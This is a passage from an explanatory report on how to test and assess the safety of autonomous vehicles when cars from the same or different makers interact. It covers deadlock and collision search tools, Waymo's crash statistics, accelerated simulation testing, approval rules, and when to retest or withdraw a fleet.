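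The paper gives two time budgets for the Apollo runs, 24 hours in its list of settings and 12 CPU-hours in its results. The shorter one fits the other figures better, because 470 to 570 scenarios at 76 to 92 seconds each take about 12 hours. The paper doesn't state whether the 53 collisions are the total for all ten runs or the count for a typical run. About 1% of EVITA's scenarios ended in a collision if 53 is the total, and about 10% if it is the count for a typical run.

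### Searching for deadlocks

A program can detect a collision by checking whether two cars overlap. Deadlocks are harder to detect, because a stationary car may just be waiting for a light. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *wait-for graph*, a diagram with an arrow from one car to another if the first is waiting for the second. It draws an arrow when the first car has stood still for five seconds and its intended path conflicts with the other car's predicted path. If the arrows form a loop, it reports a deadlock.

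The search makes deadlocks more likely by choosing routes that cross and adjusting the start times. If one car would reach the crossing after 8 seconds and another after 12, the first starts 2 seconds later and the second 2 seconds earlier, so they arrive together.

The researchers tested copies of two driving systems at a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. They checked the reported deadlocks by watching recordings of them. The table gives totals for the four places, averaged over five repetitions.

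| Driving system | Search program | Reported deadlocks | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach (learned) | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| Roach (learned) | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| OpenCDA (rules and radio links) | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |
| OpenCDA (rules and radio links) | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |

STCLocker found more real deadlocks than DoppelTest, which was not designed to look for them, but only about half of the deadlocks STCLocker reported were real. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the reported deadlocks that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, but the two systems had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks. A team that relied on the reported numbers could end up improving the wrong system.

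### Test programs that work together

The agents in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) are cooperating test programs, not vehicles. One uses a language model to write scenarios with disturbances such as fog or glare. A simulator runs each scenario with and without the disturbance, and a second program compares the car's behaviour in the two runs. A third uses the results to choose which kinds of scenario to pursue.

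The researchers tested one car, driven by fixed rules, among traffic that followed the intelligent driver model. The table gives the number of failures per 100 scenarios.

| Test programs | Highway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Writer and comparer, sharing results | 52 | 52 |
| Writer and comparer, not sharing | 14 | 58 |
| Writer alone | 12 | 38 |

Sharing results helped greatly on the highway but not in the roundabout. Each set-up ran for only 50 rounds in each place, so the small difference in the roundabout may be due to chance. Gu and colleagues describe the system as work in progress and have not yet used it to test how autonomous vehicles affect one another. The paired runs would help with that, because an engineer could repeat a scenario and change only one car's design.

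The highway figures also show why the failure rate from a search can't be used as an accident rate. The same car failed in 12% or 52% of scenarios, depending on how the programs chose them. To estimate how often it would fail in ordinary traffic, testers need scenarios that occur as often in the test as they do on the road.

### Mixing designs

Cavaleri and colleagues present their work as a step towards testing cars from different manufacturers, but each of their runs used copies of one driving system. Copies share conventions, so testing them together can't reveal clashes like the one between left-yielding and right-yielding robots in the warehouse. It can also exaggerate a problem, because two copies of a very cautious car may wait for each other indefinitely when a less cautious design would have gone first. Mixed traffic could therefore produce more or fewer failures than tests with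 copies suggest.

Tools exist for testing cars with different driving systems together. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) describes a test platform with 12 driving systems, any number of autonomous cars and a separate configuration file for each car. Its demonstration found a deadlock among three cars, but all three ran the same system. *PCLA* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2025) describes a simpler program that assigns any of nine published driving agents to a chosen car, but it also reports no test that combines different agents.

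The *CoSafe* simulations mixed three driving systems, one of which drove badly regardless of which systems it shared the road with. These were research systems, so the result provides little evidence about how Waymo's software would interact with Tesla's. But it suggests a useful control. Before attributing a collision to the mixture, an engineer should run the same scenario with copies of each design on their own, to check whether one of them fails even without the others.

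### From a failure to a design change

An engineer first has to reproduce the failure. Driving software can behave differently on each run because its parts exchange messages with slightly different timing. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extracting tests of the planning software from full simulations. These tests reproduced the same 658 collision failures every time and cut reproduction time by 44% to 78%.

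The engineer can then remove one vehicle at a time and rerun the scenario. If the failure disappears, the engineer puts that vehicle back. The less often the full scenario fails, the more reruns the engineer needs. Suppose it fails 60% of the time. If removing a vehicle made no difference, five reruns would all be clean only about 1% of the time, so five clean reruns are enough to show that the vehicle mattered. If the full scenario fails 20% of the time, the engineer needs 21 clean reruns to show the same thing.

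When two vehicles remain, the engineer can test whether the failure depends on how they react to each other. Suppose car A has collided with car B. The engineer records B driving the same route without A, then replays that recording with A present. If A still hits B, A can't cope even with a car that ignores it, and testing A alone would have been enough. If A avoids B, the collision depended on how B responded. Replaying B's movements from the collision would not show this, because A would receive the same information and probably crash again.

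The next task is to decide which design to change. If one car broke a rule that both makers had accepted, such as a limit on braking, its maker has to fix it. If both cars followed the rules, the rules are incomplete, and changing either car might work. The makers could compare the cost of each change and how many other pairings it would affect. If they can't agree, a regulator may have to choose, since neither maker has a reason to volunteer. In a set of 26 designs, whoever makes the change must then retest 26 pairs and 351 groups of three.

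### Confirming a failure on a track

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that practitioners from several companies consider some search-generated scenarios unrealistic and say they have no reliable way to judge whether their tests cover enough. A track test can't show whether coverage is sufficient, but it can show whether a particular failure also happens with real vehicles.

The engineer should first vary the starting positions and times slightly in the simulator. At 10 metres per second, a car that starts 0.3 seconds late is three metres out of place. If the simulated collision disappears with an error that small, a track crew will struggle to reproduce it, and it will probably be rare on the road too. A scenario that still produces the collision after such changes is a better candidate for the track test.

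The two cars can then drive on parallel strips of track, perhaps 20 metres apart, while each car's software receives the other's position shifted sideways by 20 metres. The software then treats the cars as if they were on the same road, so they can "collide" without touching. Two drones can do the same at different heights. This tests the real brakes or rotors and the real delays, but it bypasses the sensors. To test the sensors too, the crew can use one design's software to drive a soft, crushable dummy car on a motorised platform while the other car detects it normally. Both set-ups need an independent emergency stop.

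After the track run, the engineer compares both the outcome and the order of events with the simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) records simulated crashes in a convenient form, plotting speed and acceleration and marking the start of the scenario, the car's first reaction and the collision. If the same reactions occur in the same order on the track, they support the explanation drawn from the simulation. A collision with a different cause is a new failure and needs its own diagnosis.

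Ten clean runs on the track are strong evidence against the simulation only if it predicted frequent collisions. If it predicted a collision in 60% of runs, ten clean runs would happen by chance about once in 10,000 attempts, so the simulator is almost certainly wrong about something. They are weak evidence if the predicted rate was 5%, because ten clean runs would then happen 60% of the time. When the results clearly disagree, the engineer should measure the real delays and braking, correct the simulator and search again near the original scenario, because the collision may still occur with slightly different timing.

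## Judging whether the evidence is enough

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, supported by evidence from hazard analyses, simulations, track runs and road records. The maker usually writes it, and an assessor decides whether the evidence supports the argument. Road miles are the most familiar evidence, but driving without a crash, on roads or a test track, supports the argument only if a less safe vehicle would probably have crashed over the same distance.

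### Counting miles

If deaths occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$ needs that chance to be 5% or less, so

$$n\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of US human drivers, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

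By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million since. But it doesn't meet the condition, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. The Los Angeles Times lists three such crashes, two of them before July, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any. The human rate counts deaths whoever caused them, so a fair comparison has to count these too. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare death rates.

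### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are common enough to compare. The table gives Waymo's figures per million miles through June 2026, for all crashes whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

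Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. Kusano works for Waymo, but the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

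Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The study was still a preprint in July, and its result depends on a subjective judgement about which crashes would have been reported.

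In San Francisco, Waymo's cars crashed only 35% less often than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different human drivers. IIHS compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer if those parts are more dangerous, but an assessor should check how much of the 90% depends on the weighting.

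Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, and it pools every software version. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a total of 170.7 million miles in four cities through December 2025. The total for those cities reached 262.7 million by the following June, so more than a third of the miles came in six months. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which reduces injuries even if the driving is no better. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a car can beat their average without driving as well as a careful person.

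Rear-end crashes fell least. Waymo had 88 with injuries where human drivers would have had 169. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did but were hit from behind only 40% less often. These figures are the most informative about interaction, and they mainly concern human drivers following a Waymo.

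### How often driverless cars meet

Suppose driverless cars make up a share $s$ of traffic and vehicles meet at random. Then a fraction $s$ of a driverless car's encounters are with other driverless cars, and these meetings make up $s^2$ of all encounters on the road. If the share rises from 1% to 20%, meetings between driverless cars rise from 0.01% to 4% of all encounters, a 400-fold increase, while the fraction of each driverless car's encounters that are with other driverless cars rises only twentyfold, from 1% to 20%.

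Waymo's mileage is weak evidence about the safety of encounters between driverless cars, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a Waymo has one potentially dangerous encounter per mile and that Waymos are 1% of the traffic around it. The fleet's 271.3 million miles would then include about 1.36 million encounters between two Waymos, because each one occurs in the miles of both cars. If none of these had injured anyone, the formula above would limit the risk only to about one injury crash in 450,000 encounters. Waymo's average is one in about 1.5 million miles, or 1.5 million encounters at the assumed rate, so encounters between Waymos could be three times as dangerous as the fleet's other encounters without the record showing it. For encounters with another maker's driverless cars, at 0.1% of the traffic, the risk could be 16 times the average.

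Real fleets cluster around depots, airports and stadiums. If a car has a tenth of its encounters near a depot where its own fleet makes up half the traffic, and the rest in places where its fleet makes up 1%, then 5.9% of its encounters are with cars from its own fleet. A company therefore gathers more experience of its own cars meeting each other than it would if traffic mixed randomly, though much of that experience is at low speed. How often its cars meet rivals' cars depends on whether the rivals use the same places. An assessor should ask for a count of encounters from the cars' logs, broken down by the other car's maker, the place and the speed.

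### Two robotaxis in one crash

On 16 November 2026, two Waymos were in a four-vehicle crash in Phoenix. One was stopped at a traffic light when a truck hit it at more than 80 mph on a 35 mph road, according to Waymo's statement in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. The impact pushed the car into the next lane, where it hit the second Waymo, and it also hit the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries.

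The police investigation is open, and some details are unsettled. ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* describes the speeding vehicle as an SUV. Police had no estimate of its speed, according to a local report summarised in The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. But *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* reports that surveillance video shows both Waymos were already stopped.

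On this evidence, the crash was not a failure of interaction, because neither Waymo's decisions affected the other's. An assessor can test this by imagining a parked van in place of the second robotaxi. If the crash would have happened in the same way, the second car's software played no part in it. The same test gives the same result for a crash in nearby Tempe in January. A driver ran a red light and hit another car, and the impact pushed both into two Waymos (FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested*).

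Two minor sideswipes, in April and May 2023, are better candidates for a failed interaction. Each was between two cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed. Teoh and colleagues mention them without giving a cause. Interactions can also fail without driverless cars touching each other, as in the Austin standoff, or when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and causes two human drivers behind it to crash into each other. The number of crashes involving two robotaxis can therefore be higher or lower than the number of failed interactions.

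Such crashes also complicate the statistics. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, so the Phoenix crash adds two to its total. This method suits a comparison with human drivers if their figure also counts every vehicle in a crash. As Waymo explains, a rate of injured people per mile would mislead. As a fleet grows, more of its crashes involve two of its own cars. The same number of injured people is then spread over more miles, so the rate falls even if each car crashes as often as before.

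### What US crash reports record

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of a crash in Phoenix involving a Waymo car. The report gives the software version, the car's movement, the weather, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and codes for the vehicle and the incident. It lists the other party as "SUV", so readers can't tell whether a person or software was driving that vehicle.

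The incident code can't link the reports either. Teoh and colleagues found that each company's reports are coded separately, so if a Waymo hit a Zoox, the two companies' reports would carry different codes. A researcher would have to match them by time and place, and companies often redact the details. The IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could start, and they consider reading the descriptions by hand unsustainable. They recommend one code per crash. A field recording whether the other vehicle was driving itself, and with which software, would also help.

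Companies don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. Changes in reporting rules can also distort trends. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six this year, but NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so some of the fall may come from minor bumps that companies no longer have to report. Companies also don't have to report a standoff that causes no injury or damage.

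### Making rare events common

A simulator can replace dangerous miles on the road, but crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as they are on real roads. *Accelerated testing* makes dangerous moves far more common than in real traffic, then corrects the results for the difference. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated traffic to make such moves more often and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary ones.

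The correction is a weight for each run. If $P(x)$ is the probability of run $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C(x_i),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously in one in 100,000 ordinary runs, and the tester raises this to one in ten. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001. In 10,000 runs there are about 1,000 cut-ins, and if the vehicle under test crashes in a fifth of them, the weighted crash total is $200\times0.0001=0.02$. Dividing by 10,000 gives two crashes per million runs, the same as $0.00001\times0.2$. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 200 crashes.

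*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a way to choose which neighbour to make dangerous in a test. For each move a neighbour could make, the method multiplies the chance that a driver would make it by the chance that it would cause a crash. It adds up these products for each neighbour and changes only the one with the highest total at that moment. A failure that needs two neighbours to do something unusual at the same time therefore remains rare in the test.

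The weights also can't correct for a poor model of the traffic. In this method, $P$ comes from human driving. Suppose the model gives a maneuver a one-in-100,000 chance, but another maker's robotaxi performs it at every lane closure. The estimated crash rate for that encounter would be too low by a factor of 100,000. To test encounters between different makers' cars, the tester needs the other car's software, or enough recordings of that car to model it separately.

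### A proposal for outside testing

University of Michigan researchers published their proposal for that method in May 2025 and a fuller version, in two parts, in October 2026. They want an independent body to assess *behavioural safety*, which includes whether a car creates hazards for others, for example by braking so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. The tester does not look inside the software, so a maker need not reveal its design.

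The first part resembles a driving test. It has 14 tasks, such as turning left across traffic, each with several dozen cases whose difficulty is based on records of human driving. The car fails a task if it collides in even one case. The second part places the car in accelerated traffic around a simulated test site and estimates its crash rate. In ordinary traffic, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in real records.

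The open-source driving system Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 tasks. It hit pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crossing in 79% of cases. In the second part of the test, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may be well behind commercial software. The system also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts during the test, a fault its developers then fixed.

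The proposal only begins to address joint behaviour. In the first part, a car that cuts in holds its speed whatever the vehicle under test does. In the second part, the other cars do react, but they react as human drivers would. However, the same facility could serve as a neutral laboratory for testing two makers' software together.

### What approval rules require

*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations. It notes that most standards at the time contained little about autonomy. Road rules have changed since then, and some were still changing in 2026, so an assessor needs to check which version is in force.

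United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, has an exact rule about another vehicle. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid it when the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{12}+0.35,$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10, that is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A robotaxi that started to change lane, detected the car behind and braked would fall outside it.

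UN negotiators aimed to finish a broader regulation on automated driving by June 2026. Its drafts relied on a safety case, an audit of the maker's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. A maker could include evidence about how vehicles behave together, but the drafts did not prescribe tests with other makers' software.

The draft Chinese standard on coping without remote help would be mandatory, and regulators completed its approval version on 16 June 2026, according to 凤凰网. It could reduce the chance of another fleet-wide stop like the one in Wuhan, but it would not settle which of two robotaxis goes first.

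The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer with them than without them. The second aim could cover the vehicles' joint behaviour, because it concerns all traffic. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

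In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate or seek a recall afterwards. For example, it began examining whether Tesla had properly certified the Cybercab only after the car launched in Austin. States control how the vehicles operate. In California, the motor vehicle department issues and restricts permits, while the utilities commission decides where robotaxi services may expand. San Diego's council has asked the state for a say in this, since a city currently can't refuse a third fleet on the grounds that two are already blocking each other.

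UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that covers what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and how to assess it. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving. The Michigan researchers consider it too focused on the vehicle itself, but an assessor can still use it to demand an argument about interactions, because the maker has to justify its claims for the setting where the vehicle will operate.

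As far as is known, none of these rules requires testing one maker's cars with another's, and no public programme runs such tests, though companies may do so in private. The Michigan researchers report that there is no systematic outside testing of driverless cars, even for one maker at a time. They tested a Tesla and an Autoware car on the same track, but separately. A regulator that adopted Li and colleagues' reference vehicles would at least give every maker the same cars to test against.

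### Questions for the assessor

| Question | Useful evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which other designs will the vehicle meet, and how often? | Encounter counts by maker, place and speed | Only a total mileage |
| What does the maker assume about them? | Stated values, checked against what other makers promise | Values that the maker keeps secret |
| Which joint failures did the maker look for? | Collisions, deadlocks, hard stops and blocked emergency routes | Only crashes in which its car was at fault |
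| What traffic did the tests use? | Several kinds that react, including other makers' software | One simulator, filled with copies |
| What happens if a shared service fails? | A test of the whole fleet with the network and help desk down | Tests of one car at a time |
| How bad could the true rate be? | An upper limit, with the number of encounters behind it | "No incidents" |
| Who can check the results? | An outsider who can choose new scenarios and rerun old ones | A summary that the maker wrote |

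Each answer is easier to judge when converted into events per year. Suppose a maker simulates 2,000 meetings with a rival's car on narrow streets and none ends in a deadlock. By the same formula, the true rate could still be $3/2{,}000$, or 0.15%. If the two fleets meet on such streets ten times a day, the city could have five or six deadlocks a year. That may be acceptable where cars can go round the block, but not on the only road to a hospital. To show that deadlocks happen no more than once in ten years, the maker would need about 110,000 simulated meetings without one, in a simulator whose traffic the assessor trusts.

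### After a software update

An update can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact. The assessor should agree with the maker in advance what each kind of change requires.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Braking or following distance | The two-car test for growing ripples, and emergency stops in front of and behind every design the car meets |
| Rules for yielding or merging | Collision and deadlock searches with every such design, in pairs and larger groups |
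| A retrained neural network | Both of the above, every stored failure, and new random scenarios |
| Remote help or cloud services | The fleet-wide outage test |
| Operating domain | The hazard analysis and encounter counts for the new places |
| Another maker's software | Every test that included that maker's car |

A retrained network needs the most work because engineers can't confine its changes to one behaviour. The last row, a rival's update, is the easiest to overlook because the company's own software has not changed. The company can repeat those tests only if it learns of the update, so regulators would have to require rivals to give notice, at least of changes to braking and yielding.

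Road data will reveal only large mistakes. Waymo's fleet covers roughly 15 million miles a month. At the present rate, a version of its driving system used for two months should have about 20 injury crashes. A version that was 20% worse would have about 24, and the difference could easily be chance. A version twice as dangerous would stand out, but only after about 20 additional injury crashes.

Makers therefore often release an update to a few cars first. In 5% of its fleet, Waymo would expect only one injury crash every two months, so it would have to monitor more frequent events, such as hard stops. A small release also tests few interactions between updated cars. If 5% of cars run the new version and cars meet at random, only 0.25% of meetings within the fleet are between two updated cars, compared with all of them after full release. The maker can put the updated cars in one neighbourhood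 so that they meet more often. It also has to check that the old and new versions are compatible, because they will share the streets until the release is complete.

### When to withdraw

Withdrawal can be partial, as when Waymo suspended freeway rides in November. This keeps the rest of the service running, but it helps only if the hazard is confined to freeways. Days later, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reported on a Waymo that drove into a police scene on a city street. Waymo said that the tape had fallen in front of the car, and that the car edged forward and stopped when an officer signalled. If the underlying problem is that cars misjudge temporary closures, the restriction should cover closures on every kind of road.

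The assessor also has to judge whether a suspended service is ready to return. Waymo paused freeway rides in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, yet its cars entered another closure in November. Before a service resumes, the assessor should ask for a test that the old software fails and the new software passes, followed by variations that the maker has not seen.

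The maker and assessor should set the triggers before launch, when neither is under pressure to explain an incident away. For joint behaviour, one event may be enough. Suppose the safety case claims no more than one collision in 10 million meetings between two designs. If a collision happens within the first 100,000 meetings, either the claim is wrong or an event with a 1% chance has occurred. The operator should keep the two designs apart on the kind of road where it happened until engineers know which. The same restriction should apply if an assumption proves false, such as when a rival's car brakes harder than the agreed limit, even if nobody has crashed. It should also apply if several cars stop in live lanes at once or if the monitoring data is not supplied.

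Withdrawing a whole fleet can also cause harm. If Waymo's comparison is right, having human drivers take over its 15 million miles a month would lead to about 46 more injury crashes each month. Unless a fault could affect the whole fleet at once, the assessor should restrict only the places, conditions or pairings in which it can occur. Even when every car has to leave the road, each should first finish its trip or park out of traffic, since a command to stop immediately could block the streets.
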